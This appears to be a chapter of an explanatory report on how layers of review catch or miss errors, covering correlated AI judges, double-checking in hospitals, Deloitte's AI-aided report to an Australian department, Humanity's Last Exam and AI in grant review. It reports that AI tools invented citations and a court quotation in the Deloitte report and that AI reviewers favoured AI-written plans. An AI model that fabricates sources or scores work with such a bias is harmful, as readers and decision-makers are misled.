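A reply from the author or a second AI might help non-experts recognize mistaken criticisms. Rebuttals added almost nothing in the experiment that tested them, but the critics there rarely invented faults, so there were few false objections to correct. Rebuttals would be more useful in reviews of real papers, where perhaps one comment in six is wrong. For example, the author or second AI could explain that a paper was following CERN's rules. The non-expert would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, but could ask to see the rule or other papers that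 follow it.

Managers can judge an AI critic's objections more easily if they ask for them in a form they can test. To show that a program is faulty, the critic can supply an input that makes it fail, and a technician can run the program on that input. To show that a citation is wrong, the critic can quote the sentence in the source that contradicts the claim. When an objection depends on the conventions of a field or on a difficult derivation, the manager can send that one question to a specialist, who may be able to answer it without reviewing the whole paper.

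## How layers of review combine in an organisation

Several people usually review important work before an organisation acts on it. For example, an analyst checks a report, a manager approves it and a director signs it. In this *layered review*, any reviewer can stop the report, so an invalid one gets through only if all of them fail to notice the problem. Extra layers help more when the reviewers tend to miss different errors.

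### Three layers that each catch 30%

The example in the first section had 100 AI-written reports, 20 of them invalid, and a reviewer who caught 30% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. Suppose the organisation adds two more reviewers with the same rates, and each reads only the reports the previous one approved.

If the three reviewers are independent, an invalid report that one missed is no harder for the next to catch than any other. Each misses 70% of the invalid reports they read, so 34.3% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get past all three, and the three together catch the other 65.7%.

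Suppose that half the invalid reports contain errors that none of the three reviewers can detect, perhaps because nobody in the organisation knows the field, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. Each would still catch 30% of all invalid reports if tested alone. Together they would catch 93.6% of the detectable half and none of the other half, or 46.8% overall, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could not raise that above 50%.

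Reviewers may also try less hard because someone else has already looked. If the second and third reviewers rely on the first and each catch only 15% of the invalid reports that reach them, the three together catch 49.4% of all invalid reports.

| | Invalid reports caught, of 20 | Share caught | Invalid among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 6 | 30% | 16.3% |
| Three independent layers | 13.1 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
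| Three layers, half the errors invisible to all | 9.4 | 46.8% | 15.4% |
| Three layers, two relying on the first | 9.9 | 49.4% | 14.8% |

Extra layers also stop more valid reports. With a 10% false alarm rate at each layer, 72.9% of valid reports get past all three. The other 27.1%, about 22 of the 80, need a recheck or are never passed on, compared with 8 under a single reviewer. The loss would be smaller if all three reviewers tended to object to the same valid reports.

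When reviewers share a blind spot, the harm from rejecting valid reports can soon outweigh the benefit of catching invalid ones. A second layer lowers the invalid share of approved reports from 16.3% to 15.2%, but a third raises it to 15.4% and a fourth to 16.3%. Most of the invalid reports that reach the third reviewer are ones that nobody in the organisation can recognise. That reviewer catches about one more invalid report and rejects six or seven valid ones.

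### What nine AI judges are worth

Statisticians use the average correlation between reviewers' errors, ρ, to calculate how many independent reviewers a group is equivalent to. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if the reviewers always make the same mistakes.

Effective number of reviewers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above about 2.6.

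The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.94.

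These were short language questions, some of them ambiguous, and Kohli notes that the correlation might differ for a task such as reviewing code. The models have also since been replaced. But other panels have had similar problems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the developer, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

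The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if it helps far less than its size suggests. Using judges from several developers may help a little. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies.

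People seem to be more independent of one another than AI reviewers are. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This estimate favours people because the majority's answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people shared was not counted. Human reviewers of scientific papers also raise more varied points than AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, comments overlapped by 3% among human reviewers and 21% among AI reviewers.

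The effective number measures how informative an average of several votes is, so it is only a rough guide to layers in which any reviewer can stop the work. In the example with invisible errors, the correlation between any two reviewers' catches is 0.43, not far from what Kohli measured. The formula gives those three layers an effective number of about 1.6.

### Why a majority vote can make things worse

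The usual argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and among nine, 90%.

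Reviewers of subtle errors can fail both conditions. A reviewer who catches only 30% of invalid reports does worse on them than a coin flip. The theorem then implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to catch an invalid report. If three such reviewers vote independently and the majority decides, they catch 21.6% of invalid reports, and nine would catch about 10%. If any one of the three can stop a report, they catch 65.7% of invalid reports but also stop 27.1% of valid ones, compared with 2.8% under the majority rule.

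Shared blind spots violate the second condition. If nobody on a panel can recognise a certain kind of error, the panel will unanimously approve work that contains it, however many members it has. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A director who sees nine approvals and no objections could therefore be far too confident in the work.

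### What reaches the top of a chain of approval

Reviewers in an organisation often have different skills and see different documents. For example, a machine-learning project's log lists five test scores, but its paper reports only the highest. The manager receives a two-page summary with the sentence "the model is 74% accurate", and the director receives a slide recommending that the company adopt the model.

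Nobody in this chain has lied, and each document matches the one before it. But without the scores, even a manager who knows that choosing a model by its test score is a fault can't see that it happened, and the director may not learn that there was a test. If only the analyst saw the log and had a 30% chance of noticing the problem, the whole chain has only a 30% chance of catching it, even though three people signed off.

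More senior reviewers also tend to have less time and less knowledge of the field. The analyst may have three days and some training in the field, while the director has ten minutes and is responsible for six other fields. This arrangement is sensible if the director's job is to decide whether the model is worth buying, assuming it is accurate, since a director who repeated the analyst's work would have no time for anything else. The arrangement becomes dangerous when people treat the director's signature as a further check on the model's accuracy.

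Each level also assumes that the one below has checked the work. Before AI, that was often a fair assumption about the author, because writing a report by hand meant working through the sources and calculations at least once. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that academic publishing also relies on authors checking their work before reviewers do. They argue that once a researcher produces more than they can read, that first check is missing and no number of later checks can replace it. That may be too strong, since a capable reviewer can find errors in work that nobody has checked. But reviewers are unlikely to find them if they have only an hour because they believe someone else has already spent a week on the work.

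### Relying on the other checker

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a dangerous drug before giving it. The checkers here are qualified, and they are checking human work. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer errors, but the difference is less than one error per 1,000, and the researchers who measured it doubted that it mattered clinically.

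Other evidence is mixed. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not established whether the nurses checked independently. An audit of hospital medication errors, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when two people had checked. The audit was observational, so something else about those cases may explain the difference.

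A second check can be much weaker than it looks on paper, because both people sign whether or not the second checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse mainly confirms what the first has found. A nurse who works out a dose from the prescription may get a different answer from her colleague, but she is more likely to agree if the colleague holds up the syringe and asks whether 5 milligrams looks right. Interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low all make nurses less likely to follow the double-checking procedure.

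Double-checking can also *diffuse responsibility*, so that each person feels less responsible because someone else is also checking. This can affect the first checker as well as the second. An analyst who knows that two managers will read a report may leave the tedious parts to them. If knowing that others were checking reduced three reviewers' detection rates from 30% to 15% each, together they would catch 38.6% of errors. At about 11% each, they would catch no more than one reviewer working alone.

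When the other checker is a machine, psychologists call over-reliance on it *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

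An organisation that puts an AI reviewer before its human reviewers should expect them to rely on it in a similar way. If the AI catches 70% of invalid reports and a person working alone catches 30%, two independent checks would together catch 79%. A person who just accepts the AI's verdict would catch 70%, which is nine percentage points lower but still far better than working alone. Reliance is more dangerous for errors the AI cannot detect, because those are the errors the organisation most needs the person to keep looking for.

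### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on income support. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. Letters and emails released since then show in unusual detail how the report was checked.

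Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance. DEWR had agreed to the team using AI to analyse the system's code. The team had also used AI for two publishing tasks, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte had trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources, but it told the department that the staff's review had corrected some errors and missed others.

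On 1 July, three days before the deadline, a DEWR official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes and references. In the version DEWR released, nine items concern broken links and three concern page numbers. Colleagues had until the end of the next day to send further comments, and some may have commented on the substance. But this official had clearly been opening links, and could have searched for the sources behind the broken ones to check whether they existed.

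Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, did ask. He had found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports. On 22 August, a journalist asked DEWR about two non-existent books attributed to one legal scholar and a non-existent article attributed to another. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and supplied corrections for eleven footnotes.

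Five days later the journalist wrote again. The report attributed a judge's quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order has no such paragraphs. Deloitte had concentrated its recheck on the sources in the first enquiry and missed the invented quotation.

| Who checked | What they were checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's team, before delivery | AI output against the sources | Corrected some errors and missed others |
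| A DEWR official, 1 July | Footnotes and references, for formatting | Listed broken links and page numbers |
| Deloitte, 22 August | The sources that the journalist had named | Corrected eleven footnotes, missed the false quotation |
| DEWR, after the first enquiry | Every reference, line by line | Marked 59 entries for review |
| Reviewers under Deloitte's chief risk officer, September | Both documents that Deloitte had delivered | Produced a new version, which later needed more corrections |

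Even the line-by-line check was inconsistent. The report cited a 2017 ombudsman's report as number 3 of that year, when it was number 2. DEWR's checkers flagged this mistake in three footnotes but marked the same citation accurate in two others, although they knew the references were unreliable, had the correct document and were looking for this kind of error. Many of their 59 entries were for minor or repeated errors, such as a wrong publication date. According to DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version in February 2026.

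Rudge's expertise helped him notice that the book did not exist, since he knew his colleagues' work. But any of the earlier checkers could have discovered this without legal training by searching for the title. The first layers failed mainly because nobody made sure this tedious check was done. Deloitte's chief executive acknowledged this in October, when Deloitte (2025) apologised for not following appropriate review and oversight processes.

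An error that was harder to detect would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. The journalist also objected that Deloitte had supported a recommendation by citing a real article in which Terry Carney, another welfare academic, argues against it. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and defended its reading. A reviewer has to understand both the article and the recommendation to settle that dispute.

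The report's main findings could still be correct despite the false references. The findings rested largely on an analysis of computer code, and Deloitte maintained throughout that they were sound. However, DEWR warned that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis. That concern was justified, because readers who cannot check the code have to judge the analysis partly by how carefully Deloitte handled the parts of the report they can check.

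Deloitte also bore some financial liability. DEWR asked for the last instalment back because the contract had made it conditional on a report of professional quality. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of about A$440,000, or 22% of the price, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a political party's press release on a Senate hearing. DEWR might have recovered nothing if an outsider had not read the footnotes. In October 2026, Western Australia was seeking its own refund from Deloitte for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

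### The checks on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI systems. People wrote the questions and official answers, so this is a case of experts reviewing human work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes several stages of review. Even so, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, concluded from the published literature in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading.

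Few of the stages were designed to find wrong answers.

| Stage | Its main purpose |
|---|---|
| Leading AI models attempt the question | To remove questions that AI could already answer |
| Reviewers with graduate-level training read it | To judge and improve the question |
| Organisers and experts approve it | To select questions for the final set |
| The public reviews the released questions | To find remaining faults |

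The reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. That may have been enough time to spot a vague or trivial question, but even a reviewer with a doctorate in chemistry may need to read several papers to know whether an obscure claim about a molecule is true. The reviewers were probably non-experts, in the sense used here, on many of the questions.

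The AI stage may have raised the share of questions with wrong official answers, because it kept questions on which the models' answers differed from the official one. A model can differ because the question is too hard for it, or because the model is right and the official answer is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, which removes 760 and leaves 190. They never match the 50 wrong answers, so all 50 of those questions remain. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21% before human review begins.

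This filter has a detection rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 80%. It still met the organisers' needs, because they had little use for an exam that AI could already pass. But the instructions for people reading the surviving questions allowed them to be less suspicious of the answers than usual, when they needed to be more suspicious.

FutureHouse's 29% comes from a review that combined human checks with AI analysis, and it includes answers that were misleading rather than plainly false. Published papers can also be wrong. But *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later systematic check of the exam, found the same general problem. Some questions had incorrect answers or answers in the wrong units, some had circular or incomplete explanations, and others had more than one reasonable interpretation. A clearly worded question can still have a wrong answer, so a reviewer who approves the wording has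 not checked the most important part, the answer.

An organisation can overestimate how many errors its reviews catch if it counts the layers without asking what each one checks for. Four independent layers that each catch 30% of wrong answers would together catch 76%. But if only one of the four checks for wrong answers, the total is 30%.

### Choosing a different third reviewer

Adding a reviewer who can see errors the others cannot is usually better than adding another of the same kind. In the example with invisible errors, the first two layers catch 42% of invalid reports, and a third similar reviewer raises this to 46.8%. If the organisation instead hires a specialist who catches 60% of the errors the others can't see and none of the rest, the three layers catch 72%, and the invalid share of approved reports falls to 8.8%. Tested alone, the specialist and the third similar reviewer would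 each catch 30% of invalid reports.

It is hard to find out which errors the existing reviewers can't see. One common method is to have two people read the same reports separately and compare what they find. If each catches six invalid reports and three are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 6 ÷ 3, or 12, which suggests that three remain undiscovered. But this method assumes that a report caught by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. In the blind-spot example, two reviewers would each catch 6 of the 20 invalid reports, with an average of 3.6 in common, so the estimate would be 10. That estimate includes only the invalid reports they are able to recognise and omits the other 10.

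To find errors that every layer of review misses, an organisation needs some errors it already knows about. It can ask a specialist to plant them, as the medical journals did, or keep a record of the mistakes that outsiders report. Suppose all three layers miss five planted errors of the same kind. If the three reviewers were independent and each caught 30% of such errors, this would happen only about once in 200 attempts. A shared blind spot is more likely, and a fourth reviewer with the same background would probably miss the errors too.

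## What this means for funding decisions

Funders have to decide before the work exists, so reviewers have no code to rerun or logs to read. Many reviewers are also not experts on a proposal's exact topic, because panels cover broad fields. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, point out that reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals they know more about, which favours proposals that no specialist reads.

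### Which flaws a proposal can reveal

Suppose a team asks for money to build a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The project could fail in several ways, only some of which are visible in advance.

| Flaw | Is it in the proposal? | Who could catch it before funding |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse has to interview 5,000 patients in a month | Yes | Anyone who does the arithmetic |
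| The team will test five models and report the best score | Only if the team explains how it will choose | Someone who knows that this inflates the score |
| The records omit patients who went to another hospital | Perhaps not | Someone who knows the records |
| The method turns out not to predict anything | No | Nobody |
| The team misreports its results | No | Nobody |

Proposing a method that turns out not to work is not an error, and a funder who backed only methods that were sure to work would fund very little research. But a well-written proposal can make an unpromising method look promising, and the funder will find out only after spending the money.

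### The same ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts' scores for research ideas match the scores given after someone has carried out the research. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now very old Anthropic model. The team randomly assigned 19 of the human and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers. Each had three months to carry out an idea and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

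| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while those for the human ideas changed little except on the overall score. A funder choosing by the first scores would have preferred the AI ideas, but their lead disappeared once the researchers had carried out the projects.

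It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse. When the team counted each idea once, none of the final differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Most became significant when the team counted all 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall, since reviewers rated the two groups' code equally and judged both about equally faithful to the original ideas.

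At the proposal stage, reviewers had to guess whether a method would succeed, and they often scored it as if it would. Once the work was done, they could see the results, and they also noticed problems that hardly anyone had mentioned before: comparisons with only the simplest existing methods, measures that differed from those in earlier research, and high computing costs.

Some of the proposed work was also too expensive to do. Six AI ideas called for people to evaluate the model's output, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring. Leaving out all six did not change the main finding. One of the six had excited reviewers largely because native speakers of several languages would judge the output. A non-expert could have asked what those speakers would cost and which existing methods the team would use for comparison. Both questions would have helped, though no question could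 have revealed the results in advance.

The study covers one narrow kind of research, and newer models may produce better ideas. It also measures experts' ratings of research quality, not the number of invalidating errors. Still, even with expert reviewers, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases.

### Reading the proposal and knowing its flaws

Funders ask for long proposals because they assume reviewers learn something from them. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) describes how the Dutch Research Council tested this assumption in a competition for €800,000 grants in the social sciences and humanities. The council recruited a second set of panellists to score the same 182 applications. It gave 20 panellists the full applications and the other 21 only each applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary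 of the research.

These panellists agreed with the regular ones on the better of two applications 58.9% of the time if they had read the full text and 55.2% if they had not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). When both panellists had read the full text and scored only the quality of the proposed research, they agreed 53.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The full text may still be useful. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it covered only the first round of a scheme in which the applicant's record counted for a lot. It was also unlikely to detect the benefit of catching rare flaws. If one proposal in ten had a fatal flaw and each reader had a 30% chance of noticing it, two independent readers would both notice it in fewer than one in a hundred proposals. Catching these flaws would therefore hardly change how often readers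 agreed, although one reader's objection might save the funder €800,000.

A simulated NIH grant review seems to suggest the opposite. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score short descriptions of proposals from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Reviewers gave the research approach an average score of 2.26 in an outstanding proposal and 4.33 in one with a weak approach. The overall score also worsened, from 1.95 to 3.49.

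But the reviewers read another reviewer's summary, which already listed the proposal's strengths and weaknesses, so they did not have to find the weakness themselves. The experiment shows that reviewers take a flaw seriously once someone has pointed it out, and the Dutch result is compatible with this. A panel of non-experts could make good use of one specialist who finds the flaw and describes it clearly.

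Reviewers still disagreed about how much the flaw mattered. Half of them gave the strong proposal's approach the same score, but only a quarter gave the weak proposal's approach its most common score. When 26 reviewers scored the weak proposal again two weeks later, their scores for its approach had little relation to their earlier ones.

### When anyone can write a good proposal

The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest early-career grants, 60% more than the year before, and expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). One cause of the increase is that AI has made applications easier to write. Another is that the council opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years past their PhD, up from seven, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise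 by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in Britain, now assesses nearly twice as many applications as in 2017, and its award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%.

More applications mean less time for each. A separate problem is that each may tell the funder less about the applicant. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model this for people who pitch to an employer or investor. The quality of a pitch depends on the writer's effort and expertise, how much AI improves it, and chance. In the model everyone makes the same effort, so effort doesn't help to tell applicants apart. The share of the variation in expertise that a reader can infer from the pitch is then:

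Share = (*E* + *C*)² ÷ (*E* × (*E* + *B* + 2*C* + *N*))

*E* is the variance of expertise, *B* the variance of the boost from AI, *N* the variance from chance, and *C* the covariance between expertise and the boost. *C* is positive if AI improves experts' pitches more than other people's. In the table, *E* and *N* are 1 and *B* is 2, as in one of the paper's illustrations.

| Situation | Share of variation in expertise that the pitch reveals |
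|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 50% |
| AI helps some people more than others, regardless of expertise (*C* = 0) | 25% |
| AI helps non-experts more (*C* = −0.5) | 8% |
| AI helps experts more (*C* = 1) | 67% |

AI can help a brilliant researcher with poor English explain a good idea, so funders learn more from the proposal. But if AI lets anyone imitate a good idea, proposals become less informative.

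In experiments in 2023, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches with and without ChatGPT, both in a field they knew and in one they did not. Evaluators with experience in the field then judged whether each writer was an expert. ChatGPT increased their errors by 4% to 9% on most measures, although the simplest measure showed no detectable change. Evaluators thought 45% of writers were experts with or without ChatGPT, close to the true 50%, but ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell which ones. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT made the judgements more accurate.

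Data from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, suggest a larger effect. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before language models, employers valued a well-tailored application about as much as a $26 lower price. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job, but it no longer did once language models were available. In a simulation that removed this signal altogether, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

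In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site after it introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. Funders could similarly rely more on CVs, which would be fairly safe for judging established researchers but hard on newcomers with good ideas.

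None of the evidence above comes from grants. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two US universities, along with public records of funded grants. They compared each researcher's more AI-assisted proposals with the same person's less assisted ones. The more assisted proposals were more similar to work the agency had recently funded. At the NIH, their chance of success was about four percentage points higher, and they led to about 5% more papers but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, AI use had no detectable relationship with success.

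These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more for safe projects that would have won funding anyway. The pattern suggests that reviewers aren't marking proposals down for AI-assisted prose, even though the NIH said in 2025 that it would not count applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. These correlations don't show that AI-written proposals contain more errors.

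### AI-written plans and AI reviewers

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI plans for eight projects. For each project, a researcher on the topic and three 2025 AI models each wrote a one-page plan. Four senior physicists, not necessarily experts on each topic, rated the human plans 3.52 out of 5 on average and the AI plans 3.51. They preferred the human plan when it was detailed and specific, and the AI plans when the human plan was weak.

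Two newer AI models also reviewed the plans and scored the AI-written ones almost a point higher than the human-written ones. A funder using such a model to screen proposals would therefore reward applicants for letting AI write them. Nobody carried out the plans, so equal scores from the physicists don't mean the plans would have worked equally well. In the study by Si and colleagues, scores given before the work was carried out were a poor guide to how well it turned out.

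AI reviewers also miss many flaws in proposals. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), Thorne, James and colleagues planted 42 kinds of weakness, one at a time, in six real UK proposals. Their AI reviewers caught 21% of the planted weaknesses overall. The table gives approximate detection rates by type of weakness, with partial catches counted as half.

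| Planted weakness | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The proposal does not fit the funder's call | 41% |
| Costs are wrong or unjustified | 33% |
| The timetable is unrealistic | 22% |
| The expected benefits are missing or irrelevant | 15% |
| The team lacks the necessary people or skills | 10% |
| Methods or terms are unclear | 6% |

Having the AI review a proposal section by section raised the overall detection rate to 29%. A panel of five AI "personas" used more computing but did no better than a single reading. The researchers chose a small model that could run offline because proposals are confidential. Larger models would probably catch more errors, but many funders may be unable to send them confidential text.

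Thelwall and colleagues also used small offline models to score 2,267 UK applications. The best model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the human reviewers' average scores. Given two proposals, it would pick the experts' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time. This agreement is weak, but individual reviewers did not agree much better with each other, and the model was given only two sections of each application.

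A funder could use such scores to discard the weakest proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the half that the AI scored lowest would remove about 29% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top 5%. Rejecting half at random would remove 50%, so the AI is useful, but the funder would still lose many of its best proposals.

In September 2026, a UKRI-funded cybersecurity programme used AI to reject half its applications before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, the organisers promised to look at every application again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). The Spanish foundation La Caixa has people check the AI's rejections, which is a sensible precaution if they read the proposals and don't just confirm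 the AI's decision.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Funders have several alternatives to asking reviewers to read more carefully. These alternatives address different failures, so a funder needs to know which failure it faces.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged grants tied to checkable results | Promising plans that don't work | Stops some good projects early |
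| Paying for replication | Published results that are wrong | Slow, and sometimes as expensive as the original |
| Expert audit of a random sample | Unknown error rates and careless work | Leaves most projects unchecked |
| Partial lottery | Arbitrary choices among good proposals | Finds no errors |
| Review by fellow applicants | Too few reviewers | Applicants compete with the people they review |
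| Application caps | Too many proposals per applicant | May exclude good ideas |

A *staged grant* pays for a small first step and releases the rest of the money if that step succeeds. For the hospital project, the funder could keep some patient records secret and let the team submit one model for testing on them. A non-expert can read the resulting score, and the team can't test five models on those records and report only the best.

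Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $50 million for projects costing $500,000 each, and 40% of projects will produce nothing useful. If the funder pays for each project in full at the start, it can fund 100 projects, of which 60 succeed. If it instead pays $100,000 for a first stage and the rest only if the project passes a test, and the test stops 70% of the bad projects and 10% of the good ones, each project started costs $364,000 on average. The funder can then start about 137 projects and complete about 74 good ones. This assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the first 100 and that testing is free.

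Staging does not protect against mistakes made after the last test. Replication can catch some of these, particularly if the second team writes its own code. Replication can be slow and expensive, so a funder might reasonably pay for it only when other projects depend on the result.

A funder can also estimate how common errors are by auditing a random sample. If experts audit 20 of 400 finished projects, at $10,000 per audit, and find four invalid, the best estimate is that 20% of all 400 are invalid, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. This costs $200,000, compared with $4 million for auditing every project. The estimate will be too low if the auditors miss errors.

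Audits can discourage carelessness too, but only with severe penalties. If skipping a check saves a team $20,000 and the chance of an audit is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $400,000, even if auditors always notice the skipped check. Like liability rules in general, these penalties do little about errors the team could not have found.

Reviewers can often reject weak proposals but cannot rank the good ones reliably, so some funders use *partial lotteries*, choosing at random among proposals above a threshold. This saves hours of argument over tiny differences in score and reduces the reward for extra polish. But a proposal with a subtle flaw has the same chance as any other once it passes the threshold. A lottery also encourages people to submit several AI-written proposals, because they take little effort to produce and each one that passes adds another chance of being funded.

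An application cap would prevent a rise in submissions from reducing the time reviewers have for each proposal. If reviewers have 6,000 hours in total, they can spend six hours on each of 1,000 proposals but only three on each of 2,000. Limiting each person to one proposal helps if the extra thousand come from people submitting more than one, but not if they come from new applicants, as some of the European Research Council's extra proposals probably did. Limiting the number from each university would work in both cases, but the university would then have to choose among its researchers, perhaps with less expertise than the funder's panel.

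When applicants review each other's proposals, the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, compared this method with an ordinary panel at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder. Each proposal received a median of 12.3 hours of attention from applicants and between 45 minutes and four hours from the panel. The applicants finished in six weeks and the panel in 13 or 14.

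The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. The two groups agreed more about which proposals deserved serious consideration, since the panel had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten. The comparison cannot show which group chose better, because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

Applicants have a reason to give their rivals low scores. The foundation discarded outlying scores, and the team saw no widespread cheating. Funders can also split applicants into two groups that review each other's proposals but compete only within their own group. Applicants were as confident in their own expertise as panel members were in theirs, but that doesn't show they could find errors. If applicants had AI write their reviews, those reviews could show the same preference for AI-written proposals that Liu and colleagues found,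 even though the funder had recruited the applicants for their own judgement.

### What checkable results cost exploratory research

Some good research has no early results to show, which is the strongest reason not to tie all funding to them. In the staged-grant example, the first test stopped only 10% of good projects. Suppose it stopped half, because exploratory projects often look unsuccessful after a year. The funder could then start about 187 projects with its $50 million but would complete only 56 good ones, fewer than the 60 it would get from full grants. The test would still catch 70% of the bad projects, so an official who looked only at that rate might think the scheme was working well.

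Applicants would also respond to the rules by proposing work that is sure to produce something in the first year. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve speakers of a small language. No dataset or agreed measure of success exists, and the first year might go into creating them. A rival who studies a popular English-language system already has data and preliminary results. If funders always choose the project that is ready to start, the lack of earlier research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

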